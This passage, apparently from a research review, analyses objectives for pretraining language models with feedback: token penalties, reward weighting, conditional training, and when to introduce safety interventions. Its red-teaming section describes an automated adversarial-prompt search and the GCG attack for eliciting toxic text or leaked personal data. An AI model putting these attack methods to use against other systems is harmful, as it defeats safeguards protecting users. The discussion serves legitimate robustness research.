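Wang and colleagues flagged different text for their two toxicity models, and Korbak and colleagues did not test masked loss. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *IF-GUIDE*, training models on the same flagged tokens with and without a penalty. Their penalty is related to unlikelihood but instead minimizes log p, the unstable alternative in the first table.

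They chose the flagged tokens with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one piece of training data counted slightly more. For every token in the corpus, they estimated how much training on it would raise the probability of known toxic continuations relative to harmless ones. They flagged the tokens with the strongest effect, plus one neighbour on either side of each, up to 2% of the corpus. The method can flag an inoffensive token if training on it makes toxic text more likely.

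The researchers trained models from scratch on 1 billion tokens of web text, repeated four times. They then had each model write 25 continuations for each of up to 10,000 prompts, and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. These are the results for a model with 410 million parameters.

| Training | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
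| Standard | 0.58 | 20.8 | 0.48 |
| Filtering with Detoxify | 0.33 | 20.6 | 0.46 |
| Flagged tokens masked | 0.26 | 20.8 | 0.48 |
| Flagged tokens penalized, weight 1 | 0.09 | 21.9 | 0.46 |

Masking did no measurable harm and reduced toxicity more than filtering did, though the filter selected text differently. Adding the penalty cut the remaining toxicity by about two thirds but slightly reduced capability. This is the best evidence that a penalty can reduce toxicity further than masking alone when the flags are precise.

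The penalty worked only within narrow limits. At weights of 1.5 and 2, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly. Raising the share of flagged tokens from 2% to 2.5% increased perplexity from 21.9 to 26.3. The "avocado" example suggests that both failures occur because a word's probability collapses once enough of its occurrences are flagged. A larger weight lowers that threshold (to a third of occurrences at a weight of 2), and flagging more tokens pushes more ordinary words past it.

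Coalson and colleagues also found that the penalty raised perplexity more in larger models. In the billion-parameter model, it lowered the chance of a toxic continuation from 0.59 to 0.07 but raised perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2, making the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than the penalized model less than half its size. They attribute this to the small training corpus and expect the method to scale well with more data, which they lacked the resources to test. Finetuning the standard model with the method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains a model directly on human preferences between responses, lowered the chance of a toxic continuation only to 0.43 but barely changed perplexity.

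Some of the penalty's advantage may come from the grading, because Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify both to select the toxic examples that guided the flags and to grade the finished models. They repeated the test with a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping. In the billion-parameter model, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.56 to 0.23 with the penalty and to 0.41 with filtering. The penalty still did best, but it reduced toxicity by a factor of about two and a half, compared with nine when Detoxify was the grader.

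## Reward-weighted objectives: learning less from worse text

Masked loss gives each flagged token a weight of zero in the objective and every other token a weight of one. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) gives every segment some weight, but less to segments with worse scores. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) weights a segment by how much better or worse it scored than the model predicted. Korbak and colleagues tested both and got similar, rather poor results, partly because their settings on two of the three tasks gave flagged text almost as much weight as clean text.

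### Weighting by reward

Both methods come from offline reinforcement learning, as does the decision transformer that conditional training resembles. The recorded actions vary in quality, and each has a reward. A system could simply imitate the whole record. RWR, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal proposed in 2007 for controlling robots, also imitates, but gives more weight to actions that earned higher rewards. Applied to language, the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the scorer supplies the reward. Korbak and colleagues write the objective as

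$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \, \exp\left(R(x^i)/\beta\right)$$

The reward affects the weights more when the coefficient β is smaller. The reward is never above zero, so the weight is never above one. With a β of 1, a sentence with a Detoxify toxicity score of 0.9 has a weight of e^−0.9, or 0.41, and the worst possible sentence still has a weight of 0.37.

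If "Goodbye, my dear idiot" is rated 0.9, the MLE gradients on the three logits shrink to −0.24 for "friend", −0.12 for "fool" and +0.37 for "idiot". The model still learns to write the insult, but in smaller steps. Suppose again that the opening occurs 1,000 times, 100 of them with the insult, and that the harmless sentences score close to zero. The 100 insults then count as much as 41 ordinary sentences, and the model ends up giving the insult a probability of 4.3% instead of 10%.

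This also limits what the method can achieve. With a β of 1, every sentence gets at least 0.37 times the weight of a perfectly clean one. In any given context, RWR can therefore reduce the average toxicity of the next sentence by a factor of at most 2.7, even if the model fits the weighted data perfectly. Conditional training reduced average toxicity by a factor of 13. RWR comes close to its limit only if a few sentences are certainly toxic and the rest are clean. If every sentence had the same 1.4% chance of being toxic, all the weights would be equal and nothing would change.

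### Comparing each score with an expectation

AWR, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2019, subtracts an estimate of the expected reward before computing the weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left[ \alpha \, e^{A_{ij}/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{\le i}_{<j}) - (1-\alpha) A_{ij}^2 \right], \qquad A_{ij} = R(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j)$$

V is the model's estimate, at each token, of the reward the whole segment will get. An extra linear layer on top of the language model produces this estimate, which otherwise shares the language model's parameters. The advantage, A, is the reward minus this estimate. The second term trains the estimate by penalizing its squared error, and α sets the relative weight of this task and text prediction.

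Suppose β is 1 and the model is training on a hostile forum thread, where it predicts a reward of −0.5. A polite sentence with a reward of zero gets a weight of 1.65, and a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.9 gets 0.67. On a gardening page, where the model predicts a reward of −0.01, the weights are 1.01 and 0.41. In both cases the toxic sentence gets 0.41 times the weight of the polite one, the same ratio as under RWR.

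AWR therefore changes how much the model learns from each context, but not the relative weights of good and bad continuations within it. A model that fitted the weighted data perfectly would assign the same probabilities under either method, which may be why the two performed similarly. The subtraction is useful when even the best action in some situations earns little reward, because RWR would learn slowly from those situations, while AWR would still learn which action is best.

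This argument assumes that the model makes its estimate before processing the token. If it had already processed "idiot", it would predict a toxic rating, the advantage would be close to zero, and the insult would get almost full weight. The published formula doesn't specify whether the estimate comes before or after the token.

### The weights in the experiment

Korbak and colleagues chose β separately for each task and method. The table shows the weight of a typical bad segment relative to a perfectly clean one in the same context. It also shows the number of parameter updates during training, which follows from the batch size (the number of text sequences per update). Each MLE model received about 50,000 updates.

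| Segment | Method | β | Relative weight | Updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence rated 0.9 toxic | RWR | 1 | 0.41 | 3,147 |
| | AWR | 1 | 0.41 | 3,147 |
| One personal detail in 100 characters | RWR | 10 | 0.999 | 50,354 |
| | AWR | 0.1 | 0.90 | 50,354 |
| One style violation in 40 characters | RWR | 10 | 0.998 | 50,354 |
| | AWR | 1 | 0.98 | 12,588 |

For personal data and Python style, RWR was almost the same as MLE. The scorers count detections per character, so the rewards are tiny, and dividing them by 10 makes them even smaller. Even a ten-character signature containing one name keeps 99% of its weight.

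The records of the released models mostly match these settings. The page for the personal-data RWR model, *gifted_hugle* on Hugging Face (a site where researchers share models and data), lists a β of 10. The pages for *kejian/final-rwr* on Hugging Face and *kejian/final-awr* on AlphaNeural describe Python runs that also match the paper, although Korbak and colleagues link to other runs in the documentation for their code.

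For toxicity, however, the paper gives RWR a β of 1, while the Hugging Face page for the released model, *keen_clarke*, gives 10. If 10 is correct, a sentence rated 0.9 toxic kept 91% of its weight, and the probability of the insult in the example would fall only from 10% to 9.2%. The average toxicity of the next sentence could then fall by at most a tenth in any given context.

Sources also conflict on how the experimenters scored personal data. In *Dataset Card for pile-pii-scrubadub*, the contributor rasikabh describes each sentence's score as the percentage of its words that Scrubadub flagged. On a scale from 0 to 100, one flagged word in 20 would score 5, and a β of 10 would reduce the sentence's weight to 0.61, so RWR would have meaningfully reweighted the data. But the paper and the code's documentation both describe a rate per character. The filter's threshold of 0.000286 fits that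 description much better, because on the percentage scale a document with one such sentence would need about 17,500 sentences to pass the filter.

Predicting text would still have dominated the AWR objective for Python, even though an α of 0.05 gave the value estimate 19 times as much weight as the prediction of text. If the value estimate is wrong by 0.025, the squared error is about 0.0006, whereas the log probability of a token is often around −1 or lower.

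### What the weights explain

Korbak and colleagues report that both methods improved only slightly on MLE's misalignment score. For personal data and Python, the weights are enough to explain this because they barely changed the objective. For toxicity, the small improvement fits a β of 10 better than a β of 1, which would have allowed a larger improvement. This doesn't settle which value they used, because a model that learned poorly for some other reason might have failed to follow the weights even with a β of 1.

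The mild weights also fit the finding that both methods left word variety across samples close to that of MLE. Words repeated slightly more often within a single sample.

The loss of capability is harder to explain. Models trained with RWR and AWR diverged significantly more from GPT-3 than those trained with MLE, and on the toxicity task they also scored much lower on GLUE.

| GLUE average | MLE | AWR | RWR | No pretraining |
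| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity models | 72.1 | 66.0 | 58.2 | 53.4 |
| Personal-data models | 72.1 | 72.7 | 70.1 | 53.4 |

The toxicity RWR model kept only about a quarter of the benefit of pretraining. On MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 56.4, slightly below the 57.8 of a model with no pretraining. Giving toxic sentences less weight cannot explain this, because even the filtered model, which was trained on none of the discarded documents, averaged 71.0.

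Batch size is a better explanation. On toxicity, RWR and AWR used batches of 1,024 sequences, while MLE used 64. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the reward-weighted ones made a sixteenth as many updates. On personal data, where both methods used batches of 64, the large deficit disappeared. AWR scored slightly higher than MLE, and RWR scored two points lower, which is about how much its score varied between finetuning runs. On toxicity, AWR had twice RWR's learning rate and did better, and a higher learning rate would partly make up for fewer updates.

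It is unclear why the experimenters ended up with such large batches. They tried the same set of batch sizes for every objective and chose among them by training loss. An objective this close to MLE should have trained best with a batch size similar to MLE's.

According to the code's documentation, RWR runs as a special case of AWR with α set to 1. In the published AWR formula, this setting removes the loss that trains the value estimate but leaves the estimate in the weight. Unless the code removes the estimate separately, each weight would depend on an untrained number, which could disturb training. The documentation does not explain how the code handles this.

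On the programming benchmark HumanEval, both methods matched or outperformed conditional training, although neither closed the gap to MLE. This makes sense because the Python models learned from almost the same objective as MLE and did not depend on control tokens that the experimenters blocked during the test. But if RWR gave a line with a style violation 99.8% of the normal weight, it should also have matched MLE. The gap may be due to the small difference in learning rate (0.001 for RWR and 0.0008 for MLE) or to chance variation between pretraining runs.

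### Whether a smaller β would have worked

The experiment is a poor test of reward weighting in general, because none of the settings reduced the weight of bad text much. A smaller β would make RWR behave like a soft filter, as the table shows for toxicity. The last column gives the probability of "idiot" in the earlier example, where the insult is rated 0.9 and MLE would give the word a probability of 10%.

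| β | Weight if rated 0.01 | Weight if rated 0.1 | Weight if rated 0.9 | Probability of "idiot" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0001 | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0% |

At a β of 0.1, clear insults have almost no effect on training, while a sentence with a 1% chance of being toxic keeps 90% of its weight. A soft filter with this β would therefore keep far more harmless text than the document filter in the same experiment did, and small scoring errors would have little effect.

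As β shrinks further, the method approaches masked loss on the personal-data and Python-style tasks, where clean segments score exactly zero. It would still differ from filtering because the flagged segments stay in the context. In the influence-function study by Coalson and colleagues, masking reduced toxicity without measurable harm. This suggests that strong downweighting can work well, although that study chose its flagged tokens differently.

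On toxicity, where no sentence scores exactly zero, a very small β would instead make training increasingly favour the very lowest scores. At a β of 0.0001, a sentence rated 0.0006 would count only about a third as much as one rated 0.0005, although the difference means nothing to a reader. The model would then start to learn the scorer's quirks. Conditional training limits this risk by treating all sentences above the threshold alike.

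Reinforcement learning software can handle the choice of β by first putting rewards on a common scale. The d3rlpy library, for example, subtracts the average advantage in a batch and divides by the standard deviation before applying β. Suppose 1.41% of sentences are certainly toxic, the rest are perfectly clean, and the value estimate is the same for all of them. The standard deviation is then 0.118, so a β of 1 would almost remove the toxic sentences, giving each 0.02% of a clean sentence's weight instead of the 37% it gets without rescaling.

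Korbak and colleagues tuned β but did not publish the values they tried or the results for those they rejected. They used 0.1 for AWR on personal data, so they may have tried that value on toxicity as well. If they did, and it performed worse even with enough updates, that would be evidence against the method.

For AWR, a small β also creates a risk that RWR avoids, because a few sentences with much higher rewards than predicted could dominate an update. If the model predicts a reward of −0.5 and a polite sentence follows, a β of 0.1 gives that sentence a weight of e^5, or about 148. d3rlpy caps the weights to prevent this, but the formula in the Korbak comparison has no cap.

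## Resistance to adversarial prompts

The misalignment scores reported so far come from text that the models generated without a prompt. A user who wants offensive text can make it more likely by giving the model a hostile opening to continue. Korbak and colleagues therefore also tested their models by red-teaming, or searching for prompts that make a model produce undesirable text.

### The search procedure

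Korbak and colleagues automated the search for adversarial prompts with a second language model, InstructGPT. They extended a method from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which a language model receives a random sample of earlier prompts, weighted toward those that caused harmful output, and writes similar ones. Korbak and colleagues repeated this process in rounds, so that new prompts could serve as examples in later rounds.

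Each trial starts with a pool of human-written prompts and repeats three steps:

1. The target model writes 512 continuations of every new prompt. The scorer rates them, and the average rating, u, measures how effective the prompt is.
2. A random draw picks four prompts from the pool, with probabilities proportional to exp(u/β).
3. InstructGPT receives these four prompts as examples, with an instruction describing the kind of failure to aim for, and writes 20 new prompts, which join the pool.

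Ten rounds produce 200 new prompts and more than 100,000 continuations. The experimenters ran ten separate trials for each model and task.

The coefficient β, unrelated to the β in RWR, determines how strongly the sampling favours effective prompts. It was 0.1 for toxicity, so a prompt with an average toxicity of 0.5 was about 148 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of zero. It was 0.001 for personal data and Python style, whose scores are much smaller because they are rates per character.

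During the attack, the experimenters protected the conditional models as usual, by placing the good token before the adversarial prompt and setting the probability of the bad token to zero at every step. In the unprompted tests on toxicity and personal data, they had also blocked the good token, but their description of the attack mentions blocking only the bad one. If they left the good token available, a conditional model could label its own next sentence as good, which may have helped it recover from an adversarial prompt.

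### Why the rate of increase matters

The main measure is the average score of all the prompts in the pool after each round. Korbak and colleagues consider a model more robust if this average rises more slowly. The final level alone would be misleading because the ten-round limit is arbitrary and a real attacker could continue.

Suppose one model's score starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.001 per round, while another's starts at 0.002 and rises by 0.002. After ten rounds the second model looks safer, at 0.022 against 0.030. If these rates hold, the scores are equal after 18 rounds, and the second model is worse from then on. The number of rounds needed to reach a given score roughly measures how much effort an attack takes.

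On toxicity and personal data, the conditional models did well by both standards. After ten rounds of adversarial prompts, they still had much lower (better) scores than the MLE models had after one.

### The ranking by task

| Task | Most robust | Least robust | Conditional training compared with MLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | unlikelihood, by a wide margin | MLE | better by up to an order of magnitude |
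| Personal data | conditional training and filtering | unlikelihood | better by up to an order of magnitude |
| Python style | conditional training and filtering | MLE | significantly better |

Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall, and they also performed best on unprompted text. Unlikelihood came first on one task and last on another. On personal data, it was the only alternative to MLE that was not significantly more robust.

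In the introduction to his thesis, Korbak writes that conditional training achieves better "adversarial robustness than other methods". This common summary of the experiment is too broad. Compared with unlikelihood, which directly penalizes undesirable text, conditional training is more robust for personal data but not for toxicity. Both the paper and the thesis chapter note the toxicity exception in their conclusions.

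Almost every alternative beat MLE, including the reward-weighted methods. This is surprising because, on personal data and Python style, RWR gave typical flagged text more than 99% of its normal weight, so its objective was nearly identical to MLE's. One possible explanation is a chance difference between pretraining runs, which could look like a reliable difference between methods because the ten trials repeated the attack but not the training. The variation between trials shows how much luck affects the search, but not how much two models trained in the same way would differ. Chance differences between training runs matter less for a gap of an order of magnitude.

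### Insults and phone numbers under a penalty

When the models were sampled without prompts, unlikelihood probably did better on toxicity than on personal data because there are few insults, but names and numbers vary widely. Adversarial prompts would widen this difference.

Suppose that after a hostile opening, the model assigns a probability of 90% to an insult and 10% to a single harmless word. If the training text continues with the insult and the scorer has flagged the sentence, the unlikelihood gradient is −0.9 on the insult's logit and +0.9 on the harmless word's. The penalty is strongest when the model assigns the highest probability to an undesirable word, which is what an attacker tries to make it do.

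Now suppose that, after the opening, the next token has a 90% chance of being a digit of a phone number, spread evenly over the ten digits, and again a 10% chance of being a harmless word. Each time the penalty lowers the probability of one digit, it raises the probabilities of the other nine and the harmless word. If the digits in the training text are random, these effects almost cancel out for each digit. The average gradient is about −0.001 on each digit and +0.01 on the harmless word, so the model keeps writing phone numbers, with slightly less certain predictions of which ones.

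Conditional training avoids this problem. On the personal-data task, text after the good token contained no detected phone numbers, so the model could learn to avoid all ten digits where a phone number would otherwise come next. The same holds for surnames and street addresses.

### The most effective single prompts

An attacker needs only one effective prompt, but an average over the pool includes many that barely work. Korbak and colleagues published scores for the most effective prompts they found against some of the models.

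| Model | Toxicity | Personal data, items per character | Python style, violations per character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLE | 0.96 | 0.036 | 0.41 |
| Conditional training | 0.16 | 0.058 | 0.71 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.008 | not published | not published |

The best prompt against the MLE model produced toxic text almost every time. The continuations had an average score of 0.96, which is possible only if at least 92% of them scored 0.5 or more. Conditional training cut the average to 0.16, but that is still about 145 times the conditionally trained model's average without a prompt. The good token only makes clean text more likely, and a hostile enough prompt can outweigh it. The model rarely saw abuse after a good token in training, so it had little chance to learn how to continue such text.

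On the other two tasks, the most effective prompt drew more undesirable text from the conditional model than from the MLE model. On personal data, the conditional model produced about one detected item per 17 characters, compared with one per 28 for the MLE model. This is consistent with the ranking because the conditional model was far more robust on average, but the average hides some severe weaknesses.

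Both figures look worse than they are. The prompts that best elicited personal data from the conditional model already contained several items of the kind that Scrubadub, the scorer, counts. A model can continue such a pattern with invented items that belong to nobody, and Scrubadub would count these as leaks. For Python style, the score covered the prompt and the response together, so a badly formatted prompt raised it even if the model's code was clean. Part of the gap between 0.71 and 0.41 may therefore come from the prompts rather than the models.

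### Safety or damaged text

Because unlikelihood was unusually robust on toxicity, Korbak and colleagues checked the result with another test. They had the models continue a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings for testing how readily models produce toxic language. These prompts did not adapt to the models' responses, and unlikelihood still performed best.

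The check used the same fixed prompts for every model, so unlikelihood's lead there cannot come from a poorly guided search. In the search against the unlikelihood model, the best prompt scored only 0.008. The draw was therefore at most 8% more likely to pick it than a prompt that scored zero, so the search was in effect choosing its examples at random. Four clearly toxic continuations out of 512 would be enough for a score of 0.008, and the top prompt contained nothing hostile, which suggests that it came first by luck. Against the MLE model, the draw was nearly 15,000 times as likely to pick the best prompt as one that scored zero, so InstructGPT had good examples to learn from. The check is not fully independent, however, because the starting pool for toxicity came from the same difficult prompts and Detoxify again graded the results.

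The best attack on the unlikelihood model produced less toxicity than the MLE model produced with no attack (0.008 against 0.0141). This result doesn't show whether the unlikelihood model had learned to avoid hostile words in almost any context or was just bad at continuing text because its output depended little on the prompt.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Unlikelihood training made the toxicity model robust to attack but left it with very low accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, so the model may also have been unable to detect when a passage was abusive. On personal data, where unlikelihood matched MLE on LAMBADA, it offered little resistance to attack.

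Damage to the model can't fully explain the unlikelihood model's robustness, however. The toxicity model trained with RWR did much worse on GLUE than the unlikelihood model (58.2 against 68.8), yet it was much less robust. The unlikelihood model's unprompted samples were also about as varied as the MLE model's, so it was not just repeating the same few words. The penalty probably suppressed insults specifically, but also suppressed ordinary words and weakened the model's use of context. The published measurements do not show how much each effect contributed.

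A better test would measure how well the models predict harmless text that follows a hostile opening, such as a calm reply to an insult. If the unlikelihood model predicted these replies as well as the MLE model did, it would be avoiding toxic text without losing the ability to model sensible replies. Poor predictions would mean that its low toxicity was partly a side effect of poor writing. People could also rate whether the models' responses make sense as continuations of the prompts. Whatever the results, developers could not adopt the unlikelihood model for its robustness alone, because it is clearly less capable on ordinary text.

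### The limits of the attack

Korbak and colleagues report that the attack kept making progress under every method. The average score rose with no clear plateau after ten rounds, and they conclude that the models are not safe in all situations.

The pool average can rise even if the search has stopped finding better prompts. Suppose the pool starts with 100 prompts averaging 0.01, and each round adds 20 that average 0.05. The pool average climbs to about 0.037 by the tenth round, although the last 20 prompts added are no better than the first 20 added. The size of this effect depends on the starting pool's size, which the paper does not give. Even so, 200 new prompts per trial is few for an automated attack. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* describes finding a few effective prompts among thousands or millions.

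The search also covered a narrow range of prompts. For personal data, β was 0.001, which makes a prompt about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0.01 lower. Once the search finds a prompt that works, it mostly produces variations on it, and the three best prompts against the conditional model were nearly identical. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar problem in attack models trained by reinforcement learning, which tend to exploit a few successful patterns and leave others untested. A model that looks robust in the Korbak comparison may therefore have weaknesses that the search missed.

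The experimenters chose the number of example prompts and the number of new prompts per round that worked best against the MLE model. This gives the other models an advantage, since settings chosen for one target may suit another less well. It would have been fairer to tune the attack separately for each model, as the experimenters did with the learning rate in training.

The experiment used a 2022 version of InstructGPT, and a current model would probably write better prompts. It could also use attacks that the experiment's small models could not be tested on, such as leading a target toward a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* described multi-turn testing as underexplored in 2024. The attack-success figures for Safety Pretraining come from larger models that can answer requests, but Maini and colleagues took those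 requests from fixed benchmarks and did not adapt them to each model.

The adversary in the Korbak comparison could only choose the prompt and read the output, much like a user of a commercial service. It could not remove the good token, insert the bad one or change the model's weights. This restriction matters most for conditional training, which teaches the model to produce undesirable text after the bad token. The test therefore shows little about how well a model would resist attacks after its developer had published the weights.

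Finally, the attack searched for prompts using the same scorer as training and grading. On toxicity, the search therefore missed prompts that led to hostility Detoxify could not detect. This is a particular concern for unlikelihood, since Coalson and colleagues found that a related penalty had a much smaller effect on toxicity when they graded it with a different classifier.

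## Learning from the start or correcting afterwards

Developers usually pretrain a model with MLE and correct its behaviour afterwards. In their main comparison, Korbak and colleagues trained each model with a single objective throughout, so the scores do not show whether it matters when the correction begins. They examined this in a second experiment, in which models started with MLE and switched to one of the alternatives partway through.

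### Switching objectives partway through

The experimenters took the MLE models after 50% and 90% of the training data, then trained copies with each of the five alternatives on the remaining tokens (1.66 billion and roughly 330 million, respectively) in their original order. They call this second phase finetuning, although it was far longer than usual. In the projects they cite, finetuning used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget.

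No finetuned model matched the score of conditional pretraining on any task. The gap was clear on toxicity and personal data. It was probably smaller on Python style, since the paper's introduction describes the results across all three tasks as "equal or (sometimes dramatically) better". For personal data, the paper gives these scores:

| Training | Tokens under MLE | Tokens under the alternative | Misalignment score | Relative to conditional pretraining |
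| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional pretraining | 0 | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 1 |
| MLE, then long finetuning | 1.66 billion | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 1.4 |
| MLE, then short finetuning | 2.97 billion | about 330 million | 0.0023 | 1.8 |

Korbak and colleagues write that pretraining was "two to three times more effective" here than the short finetuning, but the ratio of the scores is only 1.8. The claim could still be right if they meant the reduction from the MLE model's score. That score would have to be between 0.0028 and 0.0033, but the paper shows it only as a curve. In the same passage, they attribute the score of 0.0023 to finetuning on 3.3 billion tokens, which must be a slip for 330 million.

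The difference between models pretrained with conditional training and models only finetuned with it was larger under an automated search for adversarial prompts. On personal data, it took ten rounds of attack to bring the pretrained model to the average score that a finetuned model had after one. After one round, the prompt pool still consists largely of human-written prompts, so the finetuned model was weak even against prompts that the search had barely improved. Across the tasks, pretraining always did better than the short finetuning and usually better than the long one.

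### The Fresh Start Hypothesis

In a forum post about the work, Korbak and colleagues suggest an explanation that they call the Fresh Start Hypothesis: learning desirable behaviour is easier than forgetting undesirable behaviour. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model pretrained with MLE learns to write undesirable text.
2. Language models tend to retain what they learned in pretraining, even while they learn a new task, and larger models retain more.
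3. Finetuning therefore has to remove an old behaviour as well as teach a new one, while a model trained with feedback from the start only has to learn the new one.

If all three hold, the same amount of feedback achieves more when it comes first, and the advantage should grow with model size.

The first premise follows from the MLE objective. The second has some independent support. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites later research on "alignment elasticity", the tendency of finetuned models to revert to behaviour they learned in pretraining. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies they rely on for this premise measured how much models forget by accident while learning something else, and that a model may forget much faster when the objective rewards forgetting.

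Forgetting might be slow because the gradient shrinks as the unwanted text becomes less likely. Suppose only "friend" and "idiot" can follow "Goodbye, my dear", the model gives "idiot" a probability p, and the new training text always continues with "friend". The gradient is then −p on the logit of "idiot" and +p on that of "friend". If training changes the logits directly in small steps, cutting the probability of "idiot" from 10% to 1% takes about 45 units of training, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes about 450. A model with random weights starts with a probability of about 0.002% for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. If it never sees the insult in this context, it may never have to lower that probability from 10%. Real training changes parameters that many contexts share, so these figures illustrate the asymmetry but do not predict its size.

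The third premise fits filtering better than it fits conditional training. A conditionally pretrained model also learns to write insults, but after the bad token. An MLE model that switches to conditional training therefore has to learn that insults follow one label and not the other, rather than forget them. The hypothesis can still apply if the model's tendency to write ordinary web text in any context makes it slow to respond to the labels, but this is a narrower claim than that it must forget undesirable behaviour.

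### Other explanations for the gap

The pretrained model also received more feedback, with twice as many rated tokens as the model with the long finetuning and ten times as many as the one with the short finetuning. Under conditional training, the misalignment score kept falling until the end of pretraining, so a model with half the feedback would probably score worse regardless of when it received that feedback. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback", which is a different claim from the Fresh Start Hypothesis.

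A fairer comparison would use the conditionally pretrained model at its halfway point, when it had also learned from 1.66 billion rated tokens. The paper plots that model's score throughout training but compares the models only at the end.

The personal-data scores weakly suggest that the number of rated tokens is not the whole explanation. Increasing it from 330 million to 1.66 billion, about 2.3 doublings, lowered the score from 0.0023 to 0.0018, or by about 10% per doubling. Another doubling at that rate would give 0.0016, but the model pretrained with feedback scored 0.0013. With only three rounded scores, however, the difference could easily have another cause.

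The lower learning rate in finetuning is one possible reason that finetuned models keep some of their old behaviour. The experimenters restarted the learning rate schedule for finetuning and retuned its peak, again using training loss. For conditional training on personal data, the peak in the long finetuning was a fifth of the pretraining value, and the batches were twice as large, so the model was updated half as often per token. For Python style, the peak was an eighth of the pretraining value. A model that is updated less often and in smaller steps will keep more of its old behaviour, even if that behaviour is no harder to forget than to learn.

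This cannot fully explain the results on toxicity. For that task, conditional training used the same peak learning rate and batch size in pretraining and the long finetuning, and the gap was still clear. The restarted schedule could have had some effect, but it is a less likely cause than the difference in the amount of feedback.

Conditional finetuning was also at a disadvantage because the MLE models had never seen the good and bad tokens. Each new token started with the average embedding of the existing vocabulary plus a little random noise, a standard way to limit disruption. Even so, both the misalignment score and the divergence from GPT-3 became noticeably worse during the first 100 million tokens. That is about 6% of the long finetuning run but nearly a third of the short one, so part of the short run went into recovering from the change. The other four objectives needed no new tokens.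 Korbak and colleagues report that the more effective an objective was in general, the more pretraining with it tended to improve on finetuning with it, so the advantage was not limited to conditional training.

The experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers commonly used to correct models with human feedback. Korbak and colleagues tried a version with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but excluded it because it was not competitive with supervised finetuning. The poor results may be due more to the models' small size (124 million parameters) or to how well the runs were tuned than to the method itself. The comparison therefore supports a claim about supervised finetuning with these five objectives, which is narrower than the paper's criticism of standard practice. In the forum post, Korbak and colleagues expect pretraining with feedback to need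 more data than reinforcement learning to produce a usable assistant, but suggest that it could reduce how much reinforcement learning is needed.

Another run reversed the order, using conditional training for the first 1.6 billion tokens of the toxicity task and MLE afterwards. This model received about as much feedback as the one with long finetuning, but earlier. Because its training ended on ordinary unlabelled text, the run mainly tests how well good behaviour survives that later training. Korbak and colleagues plot its scores but don't discuss them.

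They also said they were unsure whether the results would hold in models with billions of parameters. Later researchers have tested the effect of timing at that scale, though with different interventions.

### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They reused the rewritten web text and refusal dialogues from Safety Pretraining and, in one set of models, its warning tag. They introduced these interventions at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. The models with a later start saw only safe text until then, and another model saw only safe text throughout.

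The researchers tested the models before and after instruction tuning, and again after finetuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They generated text with ordinary sampling and with Safe Beam Search, which relies on the tag. They also ran the GCG attack, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". The table shows which starting points did best.

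| Measure | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety before instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Safety after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Safety after mathematics finetuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Resistance to GCG | little difference | 20% or 60% |
| Answering harmless requests | 0% or 20%, slightly | later starts |

With Safe Beam Search, the earliest start worked best except under the GCG attack, though it led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests. With ordinary sampling, a short delay usually gave safer models. For the results after the mathematics finetuning, one description in the paper recommends starting at either 0% or 20%, so the two may have performed similarly.

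Sam and colleagues suggest that early tagging makes the search more accurate because the model has more time to associate the tag with unsafe text. Their measurements of the models' internal activations support this, since a linear classifier separated safe from unsafe documents best when the tags had been present from the start. They also suggest that models without the search benefit from learning general language first, but they did not test that explanation.

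Starting early did not visibly reduce capability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% with a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. Most of the earliest start's lead over the safe-text model comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where it scored 12.7% against 6.0%. The rewritten documents may have contained facts that the safe text lacked. On the other six benchmarks, the averages were nearly equal, at 41.3%, 41.2%, 40.5% and 41.1% in the same order.

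Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models that started earlier also received more safety data. They argue that timing must matter too, because the safest model was often not the one trained on the most safety data. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a moderate amount of such data might work best regardless of when it is introduced. The reported margins of error for ordinary sampling come from sampling each model five times, so they do not include chance differences between pretraining runs.

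The success of a delayed start is compatible with the Fresh Start Hypothesis. Sam and colleagues' delayed models began with safe text, so they had much less undesirable behaviour to forget than the finetuned models in the Korbak experiment, which had first learned to imitate unfiltered text. A direct test would begin with raw web text and add the same interventions at different points. Maini and colleagues came closer to this test by adding the warning tag only during instruction tuning, which helped less, but their two models also differed in other ways.

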